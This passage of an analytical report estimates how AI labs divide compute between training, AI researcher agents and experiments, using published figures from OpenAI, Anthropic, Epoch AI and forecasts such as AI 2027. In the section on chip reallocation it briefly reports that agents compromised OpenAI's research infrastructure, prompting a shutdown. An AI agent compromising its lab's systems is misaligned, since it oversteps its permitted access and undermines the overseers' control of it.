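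A later comparison roughly fits the range of 10 to 100. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from MIRI, a research institute that works on the risks of advanced AI, compared how many tokens models needed to score 70% on a set of difficult science questions. Models trained with about 10<sup>25</sup> operations needed 111,300 tokens, and models trained with a tenth as many operations needed 1.6 million, or 14 times as many tokens, which is near the bottom of the range. Models with less training are usually smaller and use less compute per token, so the difference in inference compute was probably less than 14-fold and could fall below the range.

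Research may also differ from these tasks. Repeated sampling works well when a filter can recognise good answers, as tests can for programs. Proposals for new training methods are much harder to filter without running experiments. Epoch AI estimates that the trade works over a few orders of magnitude at most, with diminishing returns beyond that. Cunningham and colleagues add that their γ combines two studies that used different tasks and generations of models. Nobody has published an estimate for AI researchers doing frontier work.

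If the formula is about right, effective labour is greatest when a lab spends one to two times as much compute on training a model as on running it over the model's whole life. In an example from Epoch AI, a lab spends 10<sup>26</sup> operations on training and the same on inference. Another 10<sup>26</sup> operations would double output whether the lab spent them on more copies or on more training. Spending 10<sup>26</sup> more on each would quadruple output for twice the compute, because the additional copies would also be better.

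### Paying once and paying every month

A lab trains a model once but needs chips for its copies as long as they run. Suppose a final training run takes 40,000 chips for three months, or 120,000 chip-months, and the lab's AI researchers then run on 10,000 chips. Doubling the training compute takes another 120,000 chip-months. At the low estimate, the better model is as useful as 10,000 additional chips running copies of the old one, so the lab recovers the extra training compute after 12 months. At the high estimate, it is as useful as 30,000 additional chips, and the lab recovers the compute after four months.

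A frontier lab may replace its best model within 12 months. But customers use the same weights as researchers. If another 50,000 chips serve customers and the better model is just as useful to them, the training run breaks even in two months under the low estimate. Final training runs can therefore make sense for a lab with a large product, even when they would be a poor choice if the lab only wanted more research labour. This also helps explain why a lab might want customers and researchers to use the same model.

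The break-even figures leave out some advantages of running more copies. Copies start work immediately, while a longer training run delivers its benefits only at the end, and a lab can switch the copies off if they prove useless. Epoch AI also points out that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls rapidly, though it accepts that a lab can't spread the cost of inference over many uses, as it can with training. The copies that a better model would save next year will therefore cost less than they do today, so the true break-even comes later than 12 or four months.

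### How freely chips move between uses

All of this assumes that a chip can do any job, but some chips suit inference much better than training. OpenAI's fleet includes specialised chips as well as GPUs, and the company routes customers' requests partly by the type of chip available. The rule then applies within each type of chip. A lab weighs customers against AI researchers when it allocates inference chips, and considers training only for chips that can train.

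The network between chips also affects whether they can be used for training or only for serving customers. Kimi K2.6 takes up about 500 gigabytes, and a rack of 72 GB200 chips has 13,400 gigabytes of fast memory, so each rack can serve customers on its own. A large training run uses thousands of chips that must constantly exchange results. According to *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026), SpaceX had trouble linking its Colossus 1 data centre to its other sites because of connection delays and mismatched chips. It rented the whole site to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month.

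Musk said in December that rents were falling for clusters of fewer than about 5,000 GPUs without fast networks, but still rising steeply for large, well-connected ones, as 华尔街见闻 reports. He was also looking for GB300 chips to rent for Grok's customers, so that SpaceX could train models on every chip in its Colossus 2 data centre that it had not rented out. In effect, SpaceX could rent one type of compute to free up another for training, without taking any from its customers. Small experiments and AI researchers could use the cheaper clusters too, so a shortage of large clusters limits final training runs more than everyday research.

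The split also depends on the time of day, because customer demand peaks during working hours while training can run around the clock. Anthropic's peak-hour restrictions covered 5am to 11am Pacific time, when Europe and the Americas are both at work, according to *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab* (Alderson, 2026). If customers need 50 chips during those six hours and 30 for the rest of the day, research can use 20 chips for the other 18 hours, equivalent to 15 chips running all day, without the lab turning away any customers.

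Only some research fits into these gaps, such as experiments that can save their progress and stop at short notice, or AI researchers that can pause between steps. A final training run that needs all its chips at once does not fit. Anthropic's restrictions also encourage customers to move to the quiet hours, so serving uses the chips more fully but leaves fewer of them for research.

The best measurement of how a lab reassigns chips comes from OpenAI, which tracked reinforcement learning during its security restrictions in the summer of 2026. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down the service that its training depended on, then restored it with tighter controls. Compute for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows. On August 7, OpenAI restricted the Astra model because early evidence suggested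 that it might have critical cyber capabilities. Over the next week, allocation to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while allocation to other model classes rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop.

These percentages imply that Astra-class models had about a quarter of the chips in the analysed workloads before August 7, and that the total fell by only about 2%. The contrast with July suggests that chips move easily when there is similar work ready elsewhere. In August, researchers could run similar training on another model, but the July restrictions affected the shared service itself, so there was no similar work to move the chips to.

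These chips were still used for reinforcement learning, and OpenAI's figures don't show how much the move set research back. Researchers had presumably put the chips on Astra because they expected them to be more useful there, and they may learn less about the next model from experiments on an older one.

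## How much compute do AI researchers inside labs already use?

OpenAI described its staff's use of AI agents in three posts between June and September 2026. The posts give growth rates, spending per researcher and hours of agent work, which are enough to roughly estimate the total compute that goes to researcher inference, though none of them gives that total.

### A hundredfold increase from a small share

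OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the July announcement of a new model family, reported that the share of research compute going to "internal coding inference" had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI did not define the term, but it presumably covers its staff's use of coding agents such as Codex, which makes it the closest published measure of researcher inference.

The share of OpenAI's research compute used for internal coding inference grew 100-fold over the six months, so it was at most 1% at the start, since a share can't exceed 100%. It could have grown from 0.01% to 1%, or from 0.1% to 10%, and OpenAI has not published the share at either date. The absolute amount of compute probably grew more than 100-fold, because OpenAI's total compute was growing too. For example, if research compute rose by half over the six months, the compute for internal coding inference rose 150-fold.

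According to the same announcement, OpenAI's internal use of agents, measured in tokens, grew only about 22-fold. If both figures described the same work, each token would have needed at least 4.5 times as much compute by July as in January. OpenAI does not explain the gap.

The two figures most likely differ because the 100-fold figure concerns research compute, while the token figure seems to cover the whole company, including sales, marketing and finance. Researchers took up agents faster than other staff. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that median output tokens per active user rose 56-fold in the research department between November 2025 and June 2026, compared with 27-fold in engineering and 13-fold in legal. These medians describe typical users, though, and a few very heavy users could make a department's total grow at a different rate.

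Compute per token may also have risen. Larger models need more compute for each token, and some tokens take far more compute than others. At list prices for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family, a million tokens cost $30 to generate, $5 to read for the first time and $0.50 to read again from a cache. Prices are only a rough guide to compute, but a change in the mix of tokens could clearly make the two growth rates differ. OpenAI's efficiency gains in GPT-5.6 should have narrowed the gap instead. A change in bookkeeping could also have widened it. If OpenAI started counting coding agents under its research budget instead of its product budget, the share would jump even if nobody used agents more.

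### Dollars and hours per researcher

OpenAI reported in September that, by mid-August, its median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day, and its researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

The dollar figures use API prices, which an outside developer would pay for the same tokens. Those prices include OpenAI's profit margin, so the compute costs OpenAI less than $600. During a shortage, the API price is closer to what OpenAI gives up, because a paying customer might have bought the same capacity.

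Spending rose quickly. The investor Tunguz used OpenAI's chart to put the median at $14 a day in late March. The programmer Willison (2026) read the same chart as showing about $150 in June, little change into July, and then a steep climb to about $600. Willison guessed that researchers had gained access to Astra in late July. If Astra's tokens were priced higher than those of earlier models, part of the climb would reflect higher prices rather than more use. The timing also fits the weeks after OpenAI's security shutdown of July 20, when teams had to rebuild their workflows, a task well suited to coding agents.

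OpenAI also found that in mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays of eight hours each for every workday of human labour. That is about 25 hours of agent time per researcher per workday, or roughly one agent running day and night for each person. Before June, agents ran for fewer total hours than humans worked.

*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) described the ratio as more than three days of "research output" for each human day, but OpenAI measured runtime, not output. An agent that spends six hours on a dead end adds as much runtime as one that spends the same time fixing a serious bug, and a model that finishes the same job in half the time reduces the total. Over the previous six months, people had also intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours.

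OpenAI sorted the agents' tokens by type of work. In January, the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. By August, that category had grown, and so had technical help and monitoring of training runs, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction. The agents therefore used most of this compute to carry out research that people had chosen, rather than to decide what to study.

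### A rough estimate for OpenAI

Annual researcher inference can be estimated as:

cost = researchers × average use per day × days × (cost ÷ list price)

Dividing the result by R&D compute spending gives the share. OpenAI hasn't published any of these inputs directly, so the table uses a low and a high assumption for each.

| Assumption | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| People in the research organisation | 1,000 | 3,000 |
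| Average use per person per day, at API prices | $940 | $3,800 |
| Days of use per year | 250 | 365 |
| Cost of inference as a fraction of list price | 20% | 60% |
| **Researcher inference per year** | **$47 million** | **$2.5 billion** |
| R&D compute spending in 2026 | $30 billion | $20 billion |
| **Share of R&D compute** | **0.16%** | **12.5%** |

The staff numbers are guesses. The low figure for average use, $940, is the smallest average that fits OpenAI's data. It would be the average if the bottom half of researchers used nothing, the next 40% used $600 each and the top 10% used $7,000 each (0.4 × $600 + 0.1 × $7,000).

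The data don't give an upper limit, because a few people could be using enormous amounts. The high case assumes that use follows a lognormal distribution, a common pattern when a small group accounts for much of a total. With a median of $600 and a 90th percentile of $7,000, this distribution has an average of about $3,800, and the top tenth of researchers account for about three-quarters of all use.

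Two figures give a rough guide to the ratio of cost to price. OpenAI's inference cost about half its revenue in 2024, and Anthropic's reported gross margin of 40% in 2025 implies that serving customers cost it about 60% of revenue. List prices for developers may carry a larger margin than subscriptions, so the ratio in the low case is 20%.

This estimate of the R&D budget assumes that OpenAI will spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, as Brockman said it would, and that 40% to 60% of the spending will go to R&D. That range includes the roughly even split of 2025.

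The two results differ by a factor of 80, but each extreme requires every assumption to err in the same direction. A separate estimate based on agent hours falls between them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes a project in which agents worked on an AI safety problem for a total of 800 hours and used about $18,000 of compute, or $22.50 an hour. At that rate, 25 hours of agent time per researcher per workday costs about $560. For 1,000 to 3,000 researchers working 250 days a year, the total is $140 million to $420 million, or between 0.6% and 1.7% of a $25 billion R&D compute budget.

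This check is also imperfect, because Anthropic's agents ran on different models and did different work, and the $18,000 may include their experiments as well as their inference. Still, a share of one or a few percent looks more likely than either extreme in the table.

Researcher inference could have grown 100-fold and still been a small part of research compute. The median researcher spent about a quarter as much in early July as in August. If total use followed the median, the high case of the estimate implies that researcher inference was about 0.03% of research compute in January and 3% in July.

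Dean's forecast that researcher inference would take 6% of a leading lab's compute in 2027 refers to all compute, including product serving. By that measure, the high case is 5%. OpenAI's figures cover most use of coding agents and probably exclude other researcher inference, such as models that grade experimental results. They also describe a single moment in a period of rapid growth. If every researcher used as much as the 90th percentile did in August, the high case would rise to $4.6 billion, or 23% of R&D compute. The low case would still be about 1%.

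### More agents and more experiments

In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached its highest level since the company began tracking it in January 2025. One might expect the number to fall if agents were taking chips that researchers needed for experiments. OpenAI noted that the increase was correlated with Codex use, but also that its available compute had "grown significantly" since 2025.

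Growth in compute can hide a large shift toward agents. Suppose a lab's R&D compute doubles while the share used to run agents rises from zero to 10%. Everything else in R&D still gets 1.8 times as much compute as before. The lab could run a record number of experiments even if it would have run more without the agents.

The same growth makes it hard to attribute the record to agents. Agents write code faster and fix failed runs, which should help researchers start more experiments, but researchers with more chips would probably have run more anyway. The count also treats a ten-minute test the same as a week on thousands of chips, so it could rise because experiments became smaller. And because the average includes only people who run experiments, it could fall while the total rose if agents helped project managers run one small test each.

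In August, OpenAI moved chips between kinds of reinforcement learning rather than between agents and experiments, so that reallocation does not settle the question either. OpenAI expects that compute may limit research more as other obstacles shrink.

### Figures from Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic reports that by May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic believes this figure overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality.

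In March, Anthropic also polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's strongest model, as they would without AI. Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower.

None of these measures can be converted into compute. An agent might write a hundred lines of code in one attempt or discard fifty versions first, and the merged code would be the same length. The $18,000 project is more useful because it gives both hours and compute, but it was a single piece of research.

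Anthropic's R&D expense was $9.74 billion in the first half of 2026, according to R&D World. This total could be used to calculate the share spent on inference for AI researchers, but it would normally include salaries, and no figure for that inference has been published. Strauss and O'Reilly want Anthropic to disclose information about the tokens it processes for customers, which would not provide the missing figure.

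Meta staff used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, and one person used about 280 billion of them, according to SemiAnalysis. The figures come from a leaderboard that an employee built to rank the heaviest users of AI. The total covers the whole company, so most of it may have been unrelated to AI research. Employees were also competing for titles such as "Token Legend", which gave them a reason to use tokens even on work that wasn't worth doing.

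Even the cost of those tokens is uncertain. At GPT-5.6 Sol's list prices, 280 billion tokens would cost $140,000 if the model read them all from a cache and $8.4 million if it generated them all. The actual cost is probably closer to the low end, because agents reread long files and histories many times. Without knowing how many tokens were cached and how many were generated, it is hard to estimate how many chips were busy.

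### Why the missing share matters

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues from METR, which evaluates AI models, and several universities listed the measurements needed to judge whether AI progress could speed itself up. They wrote "No data available" for researcher inference as a share of R&D spending, but assumed it was still low compared with the shares for staff and experiments. The estimate for OpenAI is consistent with that assumption, although it measures researcher inference as a share of R&D compute alone. Including salaries would make the share smaller.

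They need the share to work out how fast total research effort is growing:

growth in research effort = S<sub>L</sub>g<sub>L</sub> + S<sub>E</sub>g<sub>E</sub> + S<sub>K</sub>g<sub>K</sub>

S is an input's cost share and g is its growth rate. L stands for human labour, E for experiment compute and K for researcher inference. Cunningham and colleagues assumed labour and experiment compute each triple every year. Because they took the cost share of researcher inference, S<sub>K</sub>, to be small, they assumed total effort triples too.

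The result depends heavily on researcher inference's share of costs, which no lab has published. Growth of 100-fold in six months equals 10,000-fold in a year. The formula uses natural logarithms of growth, so tripling counts as 1.10 and 10,000-fold growth as 9.21. Total effort grows 3.3-fold a year if researcher inference makes up 1% of costs, and 6.8-fold if it makes up 10%. Researcher inference could not keep growing this fast for a full year from either starting point, because it would soon need more than all of the lab's compute, so these figures only illustrate how much the share affects the result.

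The formula also assumes that a lab has found the mix of inputs that gives it the most research for its money. A lab whose use of agents has just grown 100-fold is probably still looking for that mix, so its spending on researcher inference could be well below the best level, or above it if researchers are using agents wastefully.

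## How many AI researchers can a given number of chips run?

The same chips can run many slow AI researchers or a few fast ones. The number also depends on the model's size, how much memory the chips have and how quickly they can read it, and how much text each copy is working with.

### Memory, bandwidth and batching

A model's weights have to fit in the chips' fast memory, known as high-bandwidth memory or HBM. Each copy also needs working memory for its context, the text it has read and written so far. For every token of context, the model calculates numbers called keys and values, which it uses to relate later tokens to that one. It stores them in a key-value cache, or KV cache, so that it doesn't have to recalculate them each time. Copies can share the weights, but each normally has its own cache, which grows with the context. The largest number of copies that fit is:

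copies = (memory − weights) ÷ cache per copy

A model first processes its input in a stage called prefill, which handles all the tokens in parallel and fills the cache. It then writes its output one token at a time, in a stage called decoding. For each new token, the chips read the weights and the copy's whole cache from memory. When the chips run only one copy, this reading takes far longer than the arithmetic, so most of their processing power goes unused.

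Batching reduces the waste. The chips read the weights once and use them to produce the next token for many copies, although they still have to read every copy's cache. Bandwidth is the amount of data they can read per second, so:

tokens per second for each copy = bandwidth ÷ (weights + copies × cache per copy)

Epoch AI worked through these steps for the open model Kimi K2.6 on a rack of 72 GB200 chips. The rack can read 576 terabytes a second, so reading the model's 500 gigabytes of weights takes 0.87 milliseconds. The cache for 8,500 tokens of context is only about 0.28 gigabytes, and reading it adds 0.0005 milliseconds. In theory, that gives these decoding speeds:

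| Copies sharing the rack | Tokens per second for each copy | Tokens per second for the rack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,150 | 1,150 |
| 10 | 1,144 | 11,400 |
| 100 | 1,090 | 109,000 |
| 500 | 890 | 447,000 |

Going from one copy to 100 slows each copy by about 5%. Batching stops helping once the arithmetic takes longer than reading from memory. Prefill, or processing the input, is mostly arithmetic, and a rack can do it for some requests while it decodes others. In Epoch AI's example, arithmetic becomes the limit at about 870 copies, and adding more slows each copy without increasing total output. With 25,000 tokens of input instead of 8,000, arithmetic becomes the limit at 130 copies.

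Labs can generate more tokens per reading of the weights through speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. Epoch AI estimated that this multiplies total output by 1.6 to 2.

Real systems are slower than the formulas predict. Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 benchmark runs and found that they achieved about 30% of the theoretical bandwidth and lost another 5 milliseconds per token to communication and other overheads. With those losses, and without speculative decoding, the single copy in the table would run at about 130 tokens per second instead of 1,150.

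### The AI 2027 calculation

The best-known calculation of how many AI researchers a given number of chips can run comes from Dean's forecast for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. Dean imagined a specialised inference chip for 2027 with 17.8 terabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 720 terabytes per second. It would have the processing power of 100 H100s and cost about $600,000. Its memory and bandwidth would be closer to those of a rack of 72 GB200s than to those of one of today's chips.

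Dean's model has 10 trillion weights, which take up 5 terabytes at half a byte each. Dean set aside another 1.8 terabytes for miscellaneous uses, which left 11 terabytes for caches. With an average context of 20,000 tokens, 440 copies fit on each chip, or 440,000 on 1,000 chips. To generate one token for every copy, a chip reads the 5 terabytes of weights and 11 terabytes of caches. It reads 720 terabytes per second, so each copy gets 720 ÷ 16 = 45 tokens per second.

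To make each copy run faster, Dean spread one set of weights over ten chips and used it to serve only ten copies. Together, the chips can read 7,200 terabytes per second. They read about 5.3 terabytes to generate one token for each copy, so each copy generates about 1,350 tokens per second. But 1,000 chips make only 100 such groups, so the lab can run 1,000 copies.

Dean expected a lab to choose something in between. In the forecast for early 2027, 300,000 copies run at 230 tokens per second on 4,000 chips, or 75,000 copies per 1,000 chips.

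| Setup on 1,000 chips | Copies | Tokens per second for each copy | Total tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most copies | 440,000 | 45 | 19.8 million |
| Forecast for early 2027 | 75,000 | 230 | 17.3 million |
| Fastest copies | 1,000 | 1,350 | 1.35 million |

Each copy runs 30 times as fast in the fastest setup as in the slowest, but total output is only about a fifteenth as large. The fast setup produces ten tokens each time the chips read the 5 terabytes of weights, while the slow one produces 440. The chips read about 530 gigabytes per token in the fast setup and 36 in the slow one.

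The middle setup is a much better tradeoff, since its copies run five times as fast as the slowest ones while it keeps 87% of the total output. The formula gives the same speed if four chips share one set of weights and serve 300 copies. Each group of four then reads the weights once per token, whereas four separate chips would each read them.

These speeds assume that chips lose no time communicating with each other. If every token took an extra 5 milliseconds, as in the benchmark runs that Epoch AI studied, the slowest copies would drop from 45 tokens per second to 37, the middle ones from 230 to 107, and the fastest from 1,350 to 174. Speculative decoding could recover some of that speed, and Dean's chip might have lower overheads than current ones. Still, the estimates for the fastest copies are much less certain than those for the slowest.

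The number of copies depends as much on how well the model compresses its caches as on the number of chips. Dean gives the model 250 layers, each working with lists of 50,000 numbers. Storing full keys and values for 20,000 tokens at half a byte per number would take 250 gigabytes per copy, so only 44 copies would fit on a chip. Fitting 440 would require a cache ten times smaller, which is plausible because Kimi K2.6 and many other models compress their caches heavily.

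Extra speed is more likely to be worth the lost output when researchers spend less of their time waiting for experiments. The Dublin agent that designed image classifiers spent about 90% of its ten weeks waiting, so running it 30 times as fast would have saved at most about a week. Speed helps more when experiments take minutes, or when a researcher has to reason at length before the next one.

### Measurements on real chips

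Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) measured the same trade-off on existing hardware. The benchmark replays recorded sessions of coding agents, which can run to 200 turns and more than 100,000 tokens of context. It adds agents to a system until their output becomes too slow. For the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro, the speed targets were 20, 60 and 180 tokens per second. Each system has a separate result for each target because it can run more agents when the target is slower.

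Nvidia reports that a GB300 chip ran 57.5 agents at a target of 30 tokens per second, while an older H200 ran 1.4. An H200 has about the same processing power as an H100, and a GB300 has roughly 2.5 times as much. Based on H100e, we would therefore expect the GB300 to run about 2.5 times as many agents as the H200, but it ran 41 times as many in Nvidia's measurements.

Part of the gap comes from the size of the systems. A model as large as Kimi K2.6 would fill 44% of the memory in a server with eight H200s, but only 2.4% of the memory in a rack of 72 GB300s. The rack has far more room for caches and can use each reading of the weights to serve many more agents. Tuning also contributed to the gap. Nvidia submitted the settings for the GB300, while Artificial Analysis set up the H200 itself and warned that the H200 might have more room for improvement.

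So a lab's total in H100e says little about how many copies it can run unless one also knows which chips it has.

### Why published estimates differ

Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimated how many agents the world's new chips could run. Memory limits the production of AI chips, so they started with projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory from 2025 through 2027. They converted that memory into an equivalent number of GB300s and multiplied by the number of agents each could run. They estimated that the chips could run 33 million to 171 million agents at once using frontier models, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. With the cheaper DeepSeek V4 Pro, the estimate was about 1.9 billion.

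Nvidia reported 57.5 agents per GB300, and at that rate 1.9 billion agents would need about 33 million GB300s. If Li and Bye's hardware total is close to that, their range for frontier models is one to five agents per GB300, or about 0.4 to 2 per H100e. The choice of model therefore changes the number of agents the same hardware can run by a factor of 11 to 58.

Li and Bye's totals assume that all of this hardware runs agents, though the two warn that slow data centre construction could delay some of it. A single lab would have far fewer AI researchers. If it had a tenth of the hardware and used 6% of that for researcher inference, it could run between 200,000 and 1 million copies of a frontier model. Dean's forecast, which rises from 300,000 copies in early 2027 to 600,000 by the end of the year, falls within that range. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 6% comes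 from Dean and the tenth is only an example.

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson estimated that the chips needed to train a frontier model in 2025 could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, each producing about ten words per second. They expected that by the time AI could do all AI research, the copies would match millions of top human researchers, a large portion of whom could work on AI itself.

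A rough calculation gives a similar number for 2025. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, while generating a token takes about two, so chips that can train on one token can generate three in the same time. A training run that gets through 15 trillion tokens in 100 days processes about 1.7 million per second. The same chips could generate about 5.2 million tokens per second, enough to run about 400,000 copies of the model at 13 tokens (about ten words) per second each. The model's size cancels out of this calculation, but larger models usually train on more text, so the number of copies rises as labs scale up.

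This method counts only arithmetic and assumes that chips are as efficient at inference as at training. They are less efficient at inference when they spend most of their time reading memory, so long contexts could bring the number well below 400,000.

In a thought experiment about a future lab, Greenblatt's *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025) assumes 10 million H100s and 10 million AI researchers working at human speed, or about one researcher per H100. The lab uses only a fifth of its chips to run the researchers, so each of those chips runs five. Greenblatt also considers using the same chips to run 200,000 researchers, each working 50 times as fast as a human. Part of that speed comes from working around the clock, which accounts for a factor of three, and from handing easy tasks to weaker models.

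The next table compares these figures in copies per H100e. It excludes chips used for experiments and other purposes.

| Case | Kind of evidence | Speed of each copy | Copies per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027, most copies | Calculation for an imagined chip | 45 tokens per second | 4.4 |
| AI 2027, early 2027 | Forecast | 230 tokens per second | 0.75 |
| Lab with 10 million researchers | Assumption | Human speed | 5 |
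| Lab with 200,000 researchers | Assumption | 50 times human speed | 0.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro on H200s | Measurement | 30 tokens per second | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro on GB300s | Measurement | 30 tokens per second | 23 |

Much of the spread in these estimates comes from how fast each AI researcher runs. Greenblatt's two cases have the same total amount of thinking and differ 50-fold only because one splits it among more, slower researchers. Greenblatt notes that slower copies should also need somewhat less compute for the same work, as in Dean's calculation, but leaves this out. The two measurements use the same model at the same speed, so the gap between them comes from the hardware and how well engineers had tuned it.

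A reasonable estimate for the end of 2026 is about one copy of a frontier model per H100e, running at an ordinary speed. The true figure could easily be five times higher or lower.

### From copies to researchers

All of these estimates count copies running at the same time. Li and Bye assume that each copy runs nonstop, for 168 hours a week, which matches the hours of 4.2 full-time employees. Their 33 million to 171 million agents would therefore work as many hours as about 140 million to 700 million people. These totals don't measure how much useful research gets done.

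Research agents often need more context than these estimates allow. In the recorded agent sessions used in SemiAnalysis's *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference*, the median request had 142,016 input tokens and 444 output tokens. Dean assumed 20,000 tokens of context. A cache for 142,000 tokens takes up about seven times as much memory, so Dean's estimate of 300,000 copies would fall to about 42,000 at the same speed. Some agents may need less context, since requests in Artificial Analysis's benchmark average about 27,000 input tokens.

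Long reasoning can reduce the number much further. The first AI systems to match human experts may do so by thinking for a very long time. Forethought considers a case where an AI needs thousands of seconds to do as much useful work as an expert does in one second. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand experts. Forethought expects the compute needed to fall soon afterwards, but counting copies when full automation first arrives could overstate the research workforce a thousandfold.

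One researcher may also use several copies. SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* describes coding sessions in which a main agent starts subagents, waits for them and then carries on. If a research project keeps an average of five copies running, 42,000 copies can support about 8,400 projects.

Waiting for experiments increases the number of projects that the same chips can support. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* simulates pauses of up to five seconds while an agent's tools run, with a median of about one second. But the Dublin agent's training runs took a median of 2.5 hours. If each project needs its agents only a tenth of the time, ten projects can take turns using the same capacity, which raises the total from 8,400 projects to 84,000.

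To share capacity in this way, a lab has to either move a waiting agent's cache to slower, cheaper memory or delete it and have the model read the context again later. At the list prices of GPT-5.6 Sol, reading 142,000 tokens afresh costs about $0.71, compared with $0.07 from a cache. The extra $0.64 is worth paying if the cache would otherwise fill scarce memory for hours, but not if the agent will be back in a second.

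Even when every copy is as good as a human researcher, a larger group may not get proportionally more done. Copies of one model may all have similar ideas, and Greenblatt had to assume that labs had solved this problem. Greenblatt also allowed for heavy losses from working in parallel, so going from 4,000 researchers to 200,000 multiplies their effective labour by only about 50<sup>0.3</sup>, or 3.2, before any gains in speed or quality. The exponent of 0.3 is a deliberately cautious judgement. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, is also sceptical that running many agents in parallel will make AI dramatically more capable.

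### Experiment compute for each copy

A lab with 1 million H100e would have somewhat less compute than Anthropic or OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Epoch AI notes that such a lab could do dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at the same time. For simplicity, we assume that the lab uses all its chips for AI researchers and their experiments, and that running one copy of an AI researcher takes one H100e.

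The table shows how long each copy would have to wait for its share of experiment compute to cover a small experiment or a large one. The small experiment uses 40 H100-hours, the allowance for each attempt in the *TasteVal* benchmark. The large one uses 15,000 H100-hours, Greenblatt's guess at what it might take to train a model of roughly GPT-4's ability after much more algorithmic progress. Training such a model with GPT-4's original methods would take about 400 times as many operations.

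| Copies | H100e left for experiments | Experiment H100e per copy | Wait for a small experiment | Wait for a large experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 999,000 | 999 | 2 minutes | 15 hours |
| 10,000 | 990,000 | 99 | 24 minutes | 6 days |
| 100,000 | 900,000 | 9 | 4 hours | 10 weeks |
| 500,000 | 500,000 | 1 | 40 hours | 1.7 years |
| 900,000 | 100,000 | 0.11 | 15 days | 15 years |

With up to 100,000 copies, running the researchers takes no more than a tenth of the chips, so each copy's share of experiment compute shrinks mainly because more copies are sharing it. If each H100e could run five copies instead of one, a lab with 100,000 copies would have 9.8 H100e of experiment compute for each copy, up from 9. For a lab with 900,000 copies, the same change would increase each copy's share about eightfold, from 0.11 to 0.91 H100e.

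A real lab also needs chips to serve customers and train models. If that work took half its chips, running 100,000 copies would leave 4 H100e per copy for experiments, and running 500,000 would leave none.

In Dean's forecast for early 2027, 300,000 copies share nearly a million H100e of experiment compute, or a little over 3 per copy. For 2024, Dean assumed that OpenAI had about 1,000 employees and used an average of 10,000 H100s for experiments, or 10 per employee. The copies also think about 20 times as fast as people, so for each hour of human-speed thinking they have only about a sixtieth as much experiment compute as the employees had.

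Copies can share experiments instead of each running their own. The lab with 500,000 copies could put them in teams of 100, and each team could run a large experiment about every six days. One copy could run the experiment, and the other 99 could help design it, check it for mistakes before it started and study the results. Whether their help is worth the chips they run on depends on how much more the lab can learn from a better-planned experiment.

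## What is the best split between AI researchers and experiments?

Suppose a lab has set aside chips for customers, data generation and final training runs, and has C chips left for research. It gives a fraction s of them to AI researchers, each of which needs c chips, and uses the rest for experiments. The lab then has:

N = sC ÷ c researchers, and E = (1 − s)C chips for experiments

The best s depends on how much research the lab gets from each mix of N and E. Nobody has measured this for AI researchers doing frontier work, so forecasters use two standard formulas from economics.

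### The Cobb-Douglas case

The simpler formula, known as Cobb-Douglas, multiplies the two inputs:

research output = N<sup>α</sup> × E<sup>1−α</sup>

Here α (alpha) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much researchers matter. Having 1% more researchers raises output by about α%, and having 1% more experiment compute raises it by about (1 − α)%.

Now move one chip from experiments to researchers. The number of researchers grows by a fraction 1/(sC), so output rises by a fraction α/(sC). Experiment compute shrinks by a fraction 1/((1 − s)C), which lowers output by (1 − α)/((1 − s)C). The lab should keep moving chips until the gain equals the loss:

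α ÷ s = (1 − α) ÷ (1 − s), which gives s = α

The best split doesn't depend on C or c. A lab with ten times as many chips should use the same percentage for researchers, and so should a lab whose researchers each need half as many chips.

Choosing α is difficult. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa put labour's share of the total between 0.12 and 0.35, so the rule would give AI researchers 12% to 35% of the chips. Kwa calls the model's inputs educated guesses, based partly on other forecasts and on asking around. The inputs also describe human labour, which in Kwa's model does whatever AI can't yet do, so using them for AI researchers assumes that AI can do the whole job.

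The table uses α = 0.25, which is inside that range, and the lab from the previous section, with 1 million H100e and one copy per H100e. The last column compares each split with the best one.

| Share for researchers | Copies | H100e for experiments | Research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 990,000 | 55% |
| 5% | 50,000 | 950,000 | 80% |
| 15% | 150,000 | 850,000 | 97% |
| 25% | 250,000 | 750,000 | 100% |
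| 40% | 400,000 | 600,000 | 95% |
| 90% | 900,000 | 100,000 | 30% |

A lab anywhere between 15% and 40% loses at most 5% of its output, so it can get α quite wrong and still do nearly as well. Only very lopsided splits reduce output a lot.

### The constant-elasticity case

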